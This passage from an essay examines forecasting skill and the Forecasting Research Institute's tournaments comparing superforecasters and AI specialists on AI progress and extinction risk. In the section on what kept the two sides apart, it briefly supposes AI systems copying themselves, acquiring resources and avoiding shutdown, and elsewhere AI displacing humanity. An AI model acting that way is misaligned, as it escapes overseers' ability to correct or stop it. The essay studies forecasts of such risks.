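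In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) prefer to keep the probability estimate as it is and change the threshold for acting on it. If missing a disaster is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A cautious forecaster's estimate of 5% would then be high enough to justify acting. Someone who especially fears missing a disaster can lower the threshold without looking for a more alarmed adviser.

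The threshold will still produce many false alarms if the forecaster is bad at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves based loosely on GJP's results. To catch 84% of the events that happen, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm on 50% of those that don't, and an ordinary forecaster on 67%. But the curves assume events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and the main dispute is whether superforecasters keep this advantage with rarer events.

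### The dispute with Taleb

Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his book *The Black Swan*, doubts that people can learn anything useful about extreme events from tournaments. Taleb and Tetlock made an early attempt at common ground in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguished yes/no predictions from exposures whose size can vary, and warned that using yes/no bets to hedge such exposures "can be disastrous".

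For example, suppose a tournament asks whether an epidemic will kill more than 1,000 people, and two forecasters both say 5%. They will get the same score whatever happens. But one may think such an epidemic would probably kill a few thousand people while the other thinks it could kill fifty million, a difference that would matter greatly to a health minister.

By 2022 the collaboration had failed, and Taleb and his co-authors were calling the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock and his colleagues replied that it was never an attempt to measure extreme risks. The tournament's organisers had chosen questions that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes, so that skill would make a difference. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero" for increasingly rare events, and add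 that nobody has tested at what point this happens.

They counter that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors limit their precautionary rule to systemic risks and accept that some claims of danger are frivolous. But deciding which claims are frivolous requires judging how likely they are to be true. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

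I think both sides have a point, but Taleb's objection to yes/no questions matters less for human extinction, which either happens or doesn't, than for AI disasters that could vary greatly in size. His objection about rarity applies to both. Open-ended forecasts wouldn't solve the problem. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that experts' errors on such forecasts include so many extreme values that averages may never stabilize. A forecaster's average error could then depend mostly on one very large error.

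### Why tournaments barely detect skill on rare events

If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 2% adds, on average, 2(0.08)² = 0.0128 to her Brier score compared with saying 10%. Her forecast is only a fifth of the true probability, but she gets the same small penalty as she would for saying 50% when the true chance was 58%.

Luck easily hides so small a loss. If the true chance is p and the forecast is wrong by d, the average loss is 2d², but the difference between her score and a perfectly informed forecaster's varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 4d√(p(1 − p)). The average loss becomes twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling a real difference from chance, after about

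16p(1 − p)/d²

independent questions. In each row of this table, the forecaster gets the odds wrong by a factor of about five.

| True chance | Forecast | Average loss | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 0.23 | 19 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.0128 | 225 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.000128 | 2,475 |

GJP's tournament had about 500 questions over four years, and few were about events this rare, so it could not have shown who was good at telling a 1% risk from a 0.2% risk.

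Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such events, because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This would help only somewhat, because the events would still be rare and most of the information comes when one happens. By the same calculation, the number of questions needed in the middle row would fall from 225 to about 145.

An error this hard to detect can still have serious consequences. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If 10% was right, the change would have improved his expected Brier score by only 0.016, but it might have justified spending billions on preparations. So the hedgehogs are right that tournament scores give little weight to some very valuable knowledge, though this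 doesn't show that they have it.

### Famous predictions and poor forecasters

Judging forecasters by the upheavals they got right may be misleading. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgment.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be among the few who get an extreme event right. Suppose inflation is usually 3% and a new report points to 7%, but such reports are so unreliable that the best forecast is 5%. A careful forecaster says 5%, while someone who takes the report at face value says 7%. If inflation does reach 7%, the second forecaster looks more skilled, despite having overreacted to the report.

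Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. According to a critical post on Daily Speculations, the survey data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome was extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who correctly predicted more of these outcomes were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.53. In a random pair of forecasters, the one who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes would therefore be more accurate overall only about 32% of the time.

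*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, also had the worst record in the survey, missing by 41.5% on average compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual outcome in the last period by predicting unusually high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but in the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

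Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period and that the correlation is almost automatic, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will get more extreme outcomes right and also make larger errors. The second objection is correct, but it explains the finding more than it refutes it. Readers who count only the correct forecasts can't tell whether those came from skill or from making many extreme forecasts.

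How much successful bold predictions signal competence depends on how much skill matters in the field and how often the person makes such predictions, so Denrell goes too far when he says they don't signal it "at all". He himself contrasts trading, where luck explains much of the variation in results, with sprinting, where it explains little. Getting six of seven bold predictions right would be impressive even in a survey of economists.

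Judging forecasts only after a disaster creates the same problem. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the information and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to her forecast. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 compared with 0.64). On the highest 5% of outcomes, her error was smaller (1.16 compared with 1.35). The researchers recommend grouping cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened, which here would mean checking how often disaster followed when a person predicted it.

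Success stories are persuasive even to people who know that someone has selected them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed people examples of successful companies founded either only by college dropouts or only by graduates. The examples influenced how participants bet on a new company, even though they recognised that the selection was biased.

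### A careful and a bold forecaster

A simple example shows both the danger of counting hits and the best argument for bold forecasters. Per 100 questions, a careful forecaster predicts one upheaval and is right half the time, while a bold forecaster predicts twenty and is right one time in ten. The bold forecaster therefore averages two hits and 18 false alarms, compared with half a hit and half a false alarm for the careful one.

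| Per 100 questions | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Upheavals predicted | 1 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0.5 | 18 |
| Chance that the next such prediction is right | 50% | 10% |

If half of all forecasters are bold, they make 80% of the correct predictions. A journalist looking for people who predicted the last crisis will therefore find mostly bold forecasters, but each one's next prediction has only a 10% chance of being right.

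The bold forecaster also catches four times as many upheavals as the careful one, giving 1.5 more correct warnings but 17.5 more false alarms. Listening to the bold forecaster is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct warning is more than about 12 times the harm from a false alarm. That could easily be true of a cheap precaution against a pandemic, but probably not of a policy that would halt a major industry at every alarm.

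Whether the bold forecaster has any skill depends on how common upheavals are. If ten of the 100 questions end in upheaval, someone who picked twenty questions at random would also be right 10% of the time. If only four do, the bold forecaster's warning is useful because it raises the probability of upheaval from 4% to 10%. A listener should treat "this will happen" from this forecaster as a 10% chance.

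With four upheavals, the careful forecaster may still be the better choice even for a client who wants to catch more of them. She predicts an upheaval only when she is fairly sure, but if she gives probabilities on the other questions, the client can act on lower ones too. Under the standard model behind the curves that Tetlock and colleagues use, lowering her threshold enough to catch two upheavals would produce about eight false alarms, compared with the bold forecaster's 18. She loses this advantage if she says 1% for everything she doesn't expect, because her probabilities then don't distinguish the remaining upheavals from ordinary cases.

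### Futurists' records

Futurists predict the rare, transformative changes that hedgehogs say tournaments neglect. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Dan Luu graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He found that Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due.

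The poor performers tended to apply a few big ideas to everything, such as exponential growth or the importance of quantum mechanics. Luu found that they did badly whether or not the idea was correct. They often knew little about the subjects they applied their ideas to. Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but the American figure was about 0.2 years.

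Luu contrasts the futurists with people who knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time. This comparison is weaker because Luu picked the successful predictors from memory, after every futurist on the list had done badly. The percentages also depend heavily on who is grading and how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil's admirers claim he was right on 86% of a list that Luu graded at 7%. Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, which shows good judgment but not that he can foresee upheavals.

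On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives a kinder assessment of an older group that includes the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. He concludes that they were fallible but "weren't blindly casting about", though he admits that there is no clear standard for how accurate such people should be.

Hedgehogs object that counting correct predictions gives each one equal weight. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. That seemed far-fetched to many researchers when he first proposed it and seems much less so now. If it comes true, it will matter more than all his mistakes about gadgets. But he reached it by extending exponential curves, the same method that misled him about life expectancy, so a reader in 2001 had no obvious way to know which prediction to believe.

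### Bets on neural networks, inflation and bank failures

Neural networks are probably the best recent example of conviction proving right. In the 1990s and 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, but Geoffrey Hinton and a few colleagues kept working on neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered one in a well-known image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

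A second bet was that networks would keep improving if developers made them larger and gave them more data and computing power. Many researchers expected this approach to stop working without new ideas. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor and could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. People who had expected larger networks to keep improving were right about something far more important than most tournament questions.

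A fair assessment of people who believed strongly in neural networks should also include their wrong forecasts. In 1958 the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Anyone who shared that confidence was right that neural networks were promising, but wrong about the timing by many decades. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within about five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists and were still training them.

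Other AI researchers were just as committed to ideas that worked less well. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began writing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and continued for decades. The language models that now answer everyday questions learned mostly from text instead. In 1990, an outsider looking for conviction would have found it in both Hinton and Lenat.

Friedman's record is also more mixed than Cochrane's example suggests. In the early 1980s he warned that rapid growth in the money supply would soon bring high inflation back, and it didn't. The theory behind his success in 1968 helped less in predicting when inflation would rise. Cochrane partly makes this point himself when he says that good hedgehogs don't claim to know the details. But someone deciding how urgently to prepare for a danger usually needs to know roughly when it will arrive.

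The financial analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for warning about Citigroup in 2007, before the banking crisis. One headline that Lerch and colleagues collected calls her "a seer on banks". In late 2010 she predicted that American local governments would have 50 to 100 large defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, within a year. Actual defaults fell far short of that. Her success with a bank she had studied closely was poor evidence that she could forecast city finances.

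People remember these cases because the hits were famous, so they aren't a random sample and we can't use them to estimate how often conviction turns out to be right. They do show that someone can be right about how something works and still make bad predictions about its timing and about related subjects.

### Conviction without stubbornness

Some of the people who were right about scale believed in it firmly but were willing to correct the details. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas for how a language model's errors should fall as its size, data and computing power grow. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A DeepMind model trained on much more text outperformed another of the company's models that was four times its size. Developers changed their methods and continued to believe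 in scale.

By comparison, Kurzweil expected in 2001 that the breakthrough in life expectancy would come by 2011. By 2016, 15 years later, he had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029. It can be rational to push back a forecast when the event doesn't happen, but Luu found that Kurzweil kept making new predictions with the same method after most of the old ones had failed. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that growth in any one technology eventually slows, but he concluded that some new technology would always take over, an argument that could seemingly be used to explain away any slowdown.

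Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Individual foresight* that forecasting usually gets easier as more information arrives, so someone who is right early but wrong later was probably lucky at the start. They propose a score that gives more weight to later errors. It would help check whether a forecaster keeps learning, but it would undervalue an early warning that gives people time to act.

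Tetlock's hedgehogs were both committed to one big idea and slow to change their minds, so his results don't show how well an expert who was committed but responsive to evidence would have forecast. To find out, researchers would need to measure commitment and responsiveness separately on questions about upheavals, which are so rare that this could take decades. In the meantime, an outsider can ask someone with a strong theory about AI what result within the next year or two would lower their confidence in it, and then check whether their confidence falls if that result occurs.

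## Scored forecasts about AI

Superforecasters and AI specialists have forecast the same questions about AI, and some of those questions have now resolved. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher. It is the most direct test so far of whether skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to AI. Three claims are easy to confuse: that someone was right about how fast AI would improve, that she is right about catastrophe, and that the first is evidence for the second.

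### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. Participants first forecast alone, then with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons.

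Organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) had proposed reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments. The tournament offered bonuses to people who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive rationales. Unlike a proxy score, reciprocal scoring doesn't push a dissenter to copy the crowd, because she states her own probability separately from her guess about everyone else's. But someone could predict other forecasters' judgments very well and know little about AI.

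The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a later report on the same data. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
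| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

In percentage points, the groups were further apart on AI than on any other subject, but in relative terms they were almost as far apart on nuclear war. The specialists' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For nuclear war it was about seven times (0.55% against 0.074%), according to figures that a commenter took from the full report. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from a general attitude to small risks rather than from views about machine learning.

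Very small probabilities are also hard to state. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages reportedly lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An Institute employee expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, who are more used to such numbers, but had no data on that group.

The specialists' medians also do not come from a representative sample of their fields. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In addition, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about AI.

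### Who was right about the speed of progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). It found the same for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The last two columns give the Brier scores those probabilities would earn on yes/no questions.

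| Milestone | Superforecasters | Specialists | Brier, superforecasters | Brier, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.64 | 1.17 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50, so neither group did well. The specialists were less wrong on all four questions. The superforecasters typically expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems did so in July 2025.

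On these milestones, the specialists were more accurate than people whom GJP had selected for accuracy. But four questions are a small sample, and all four depended largely on one development, the rapid improvement of language models. The Institute also singled out these four as surprises, and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. If individual scores are normally distributed, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

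Forecasts about green technology help to explain why the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were closer to the truth.

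The climate forecasters and the AI specialists were mostly different people, so the climate forecasts don't count against the AI specialists personally. But they do suggest another explanation for the AI result. If specialists generally expect a lot from their own field, some will look far-sighted whenever a field advances quickly, whether or not they saw anything that outsiders missed.

Individual participants, both specialists and superforecasters, were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also been less accurate than trend rules. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or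 quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change therefore worked well across the tournament as a whole, but it made forecasts about AI less accurate.

The Institute's accounts of the tournament and its scoring don't report AOT scores or compare accuracy with how often or how far people updated. So although we know how superforecasters and specialists did as groups, we don't know whether the specialists who were more open-minded, or who revised in small steps, made more accurate forecasts about AI.

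### Short-run accuracy and estimates of risk

The Institute also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

That rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Even with usable data from all 169 participants, the test could easily miss a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and because some dropped out, it could miss a somewhat larger one. Luck in the short-run scores would make any link even harder to detect. The test also covers accuracy on every subject, including hydrogen prices. Accuracy on AI alone might be more closely related to views on AI risk, but a handful of overlapping AI questions can't measure it well in one person.

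People who disagreed about extinction often agreed about AI in the next few years, so their scored forecasts differed less than their risk estimates suggest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk were particularly extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

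Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to get an embarrassing score. That would fit Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs do worst on distant questions. But the pattern could also arise without motivated reasoning, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepts that motivated reasoning may play some part but finds it unconvincing as an explanation without further evidence.

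### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants hadn't argued for long enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, couldn't make up for that. The Institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023.

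*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers had found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

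The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Argument explains little of even this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

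The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points, but the changes in odds were similar in size. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its opponents did. But three concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied with their opponents, and some people still felt misunderstood, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than the lists suggest.

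This project didn't report AOT scores either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The Institute left both ideas for later research. Neither difference would show which group is right, and in GJP people who called themselves conscientious were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

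### What kept the two sides apart

The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should bring their views closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and a no would lower her estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance, and a yes would raise his estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Most of that reduction comes from the concerned participant slightly lowering her estimate if the answer is no.

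The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

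The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing at least one very bad outcome in that time, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being. They still disagreed widely about the period before 2100, even when the question used a milder definition of disaster than extinction. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before then was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

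Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting assumptions behind these numbers. The sceptics began with the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

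The sceptics would probably score as more fox-like on Tetlock's questionnaire, since they distrusted long arguments from theory. But a sceptic who applies "the world changes slowly" to every question also relies on one big idea. Neither group was given the questionnaire, and a judgement about which group sounds more fox-like would depend heavily on who made it.

### A panel that forecasts every month

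*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Every month, the project surveys AI researchers, economists, people in industry, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. It will run for three years, according to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

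Superforecasters and experts have given similar answers in most of the early surveys. Where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress, as they did in 2022. Experts expect much faster progress than the public does, but much slower than the leaders of AI companies predict. The Institute found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy.

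Forecasts about the speed of progress can be hard to score. In August and September 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, hard problems in mathematics.

If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply about 6% a year. If the event happened, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.32 whether it happened in the first year or the last, so the score alone couldn't show whether the experts had expected progress at the right speed.

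Two disputes show that the panel's results need careful reading. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Institute first presented one figure as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A respondent who thought rapid progress impossible would still answer 20% if she expected a fifth of panellists to choose "rapid" however things turned out. The Institute corrected the wording. In 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a summary of forecasts about when AI would overtake superforecasters omitted important detail from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

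The panel could eventually provide a record of how AI specialists update, which the other studies lack. Its eighth survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat an earlier question. That question is about AI's effect on society by 2040, so researchers won't be able to compare the revisions with the outcome for a long time. If the panel repeated questions with deadlines a few months away, researchers could measure much sooner how much specialists revise their forecasts and how accurate those same specialists are.

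### Whether speed is evidence about catastrophe

The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them more about future progress. People who worry about catastrophe can argue that this record is also a reason to trust the specialists about danger. The superforecasters seem to have done worse on AI benchmarks because they assumed that the world changes slowly, and the same assumption supports their low estimates of extinction risk. One of the two sides' main disagreements in 2023 was also about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities. If that happens in the 2040s rather than the 2400s, people will have much less time to learn how to control AI.

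Sceptics can reply that a technology can improve quickly without becoming deadly. Extinction also requires that AI systems develop dangerous goals, that they are able to kill everyone, and that society fails to stop them. A high score on MATH is not direct evidence of any of these. The participants in the 2023 project seem to have agreed, since progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for them. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems was expected to leave the typical pair slightly further apart.

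A rough calculation shows how much the speed of progress could matter. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, sees a 10% chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2100, and assumes there is no risk unless it does. If he became certain that AI would reach that level by then, his estimate would rise tenfold to 1.2%, still far below 20%. For speed alone to raise his estimate to 20%, he would have to have started with only a 0.6% chance of such AI arriving by 2100. However, this calculation holds fixed the probabilities of the other steps towards catastrophe, and faster progress could raise them by giving society less time to prepare.

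The specialists gave each of the four milestones between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the milestones were independent, the outcomes would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise, which favours the specialists' view by about 3 to 1.

Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have put extinction from AI halfway between their medians, at 1.7%. Applying the full 3 to 1 ratio in the specialists' favor to extinction would raise her estimate to 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 to 1 would raise it to 3.0%. Applying the full ratio is the assumption most favorable to the specialists, and the lack of any correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates counts against it. The choice of specialists matters more than the choice of ratio.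 The tournament's median AI specialist gave extinction a 3% chance, while the concerned participants in 2023 gave a slightly broader catastrophe 20%. The record on benchmarks is that of the tournament's specialists.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) tried to separate the speed of AI progress from its consequences more directly. It asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. People who disagree about whether AI will achieve those results can then see whether they also disagree about the effects. The survey had 18 participants and there are no outcomes yet, so it is more a pilot for this kind of test than evidence for either side.

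More of the forecasts can be scored in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%, so if it happens, it would favour the specialists' view of how fast AI is advancing by 9 to 1. The Institute says it doesn't know how much accurate forecasts about AI in 2030 should add to anyone's credibility about 2100.

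Not all forecasters with good records think the risk is low, either. Contributors to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* and to the comments on the tournament's announcement point to Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions that gave estimates of AI risk well above the typical superforecaster's. One commenter admits that such examples are few and that people in the same community influence each other. Still, the examples show that whether "the best forecasters think the risk is low" depends on which good forecasters one asks.

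## Whether a non-expert can use these habits to choose whom to trust on AI catastrophe

A reader who hears one informed person put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 20% could simply trust whichever of them seems more open-minded. This shortcut works only if five things are true.

1. She can recognise the habit in essays, interviews and posts.
2. The habit goes with accuracy on a question that stays open for decades, as well as in tournaments.
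3. It still separates people whom employers, editors and audiences have already selected for being clever and articulate.
4. It remains a sign of good judgment once people know that audiences like it.
5. It adds something to track records and the opinions of other experts.

The inference fails if any of these is false, and it becomes very weak if several are only partly true.

### Recognising an open mind

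In one study, students who had worked together on a course for months rated themselves and each other on intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. Students who rated themselves as humble also tended to strike their classmates as open to new ideas. But classmates' ratings of humility mainly followed agreeableness. They may have been giving pleasant people credit for open minds, and a reader watching an interview with a warm, patient AI researcher could easily do the same.

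Other people can detect open-mindedness to some extent. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) scored it separately from related qualities such as willingness to take correction. People's answers about themselves agreed adequately with informants' answers about them. But informants usually know the person they describe, so the finding may not apply to someone who has only read two of that person's essays.

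A reader who doesn't know the writer has to rely on cues in the text. Baron (2019) suggests two: the writer shows that she has considered other conclusions, or indicates that high confidence isn't justified. In experiments with short statements, readers who scored higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking were more sensitive to both cues. Two readers of the same article may therefore disagree about how trustworthy its author is because they give these cues different weight. Even experienced forecasters in the Good Judgment Project agreed only weakly when they used a checklist to rate how useful each other's rationales were.

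Guessing someone's AOT score correctly also wouldn't help a reader detect myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own side, which is the bias they most need to detect on AI catastrophe. The AOT questionnaires predict performance on most tests of rational thinking, but they don't predict who avoids myside bias.

Firmness is also hard to interpret, because an adviser who still puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% after a long debate may be dogmatic or may have heard nothing new. *Measuring Virtuous Responses to Peer Disagreement* (Beebe and Matheson, 2022) describes a dispute between philosophers who see giving ground to an equally qualified opponent as humility and others who think standing firm can show courage.

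### How audiences react to doubt and changes of mind

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability. When participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. People will probably prefer an AI researcher who says "10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%" to one who says "I really don't know", though both may have the same doubts.

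Changing a forecast has a more mixed effect on trust. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020), 368 students advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw forecasts made two days and one day ahead, then learned how much snow fell. Revising the forecast lowered their trust by 0.14 points on a six-point scale, while getting the snowfall wrong lowered it by 0.42. In a later experiment based on historical forecasts, revisions increased trust. People can judge snow forecasters mainly by results, but they can't do that with AI catastrophe, so how consistent a forecaster seems may matter more.

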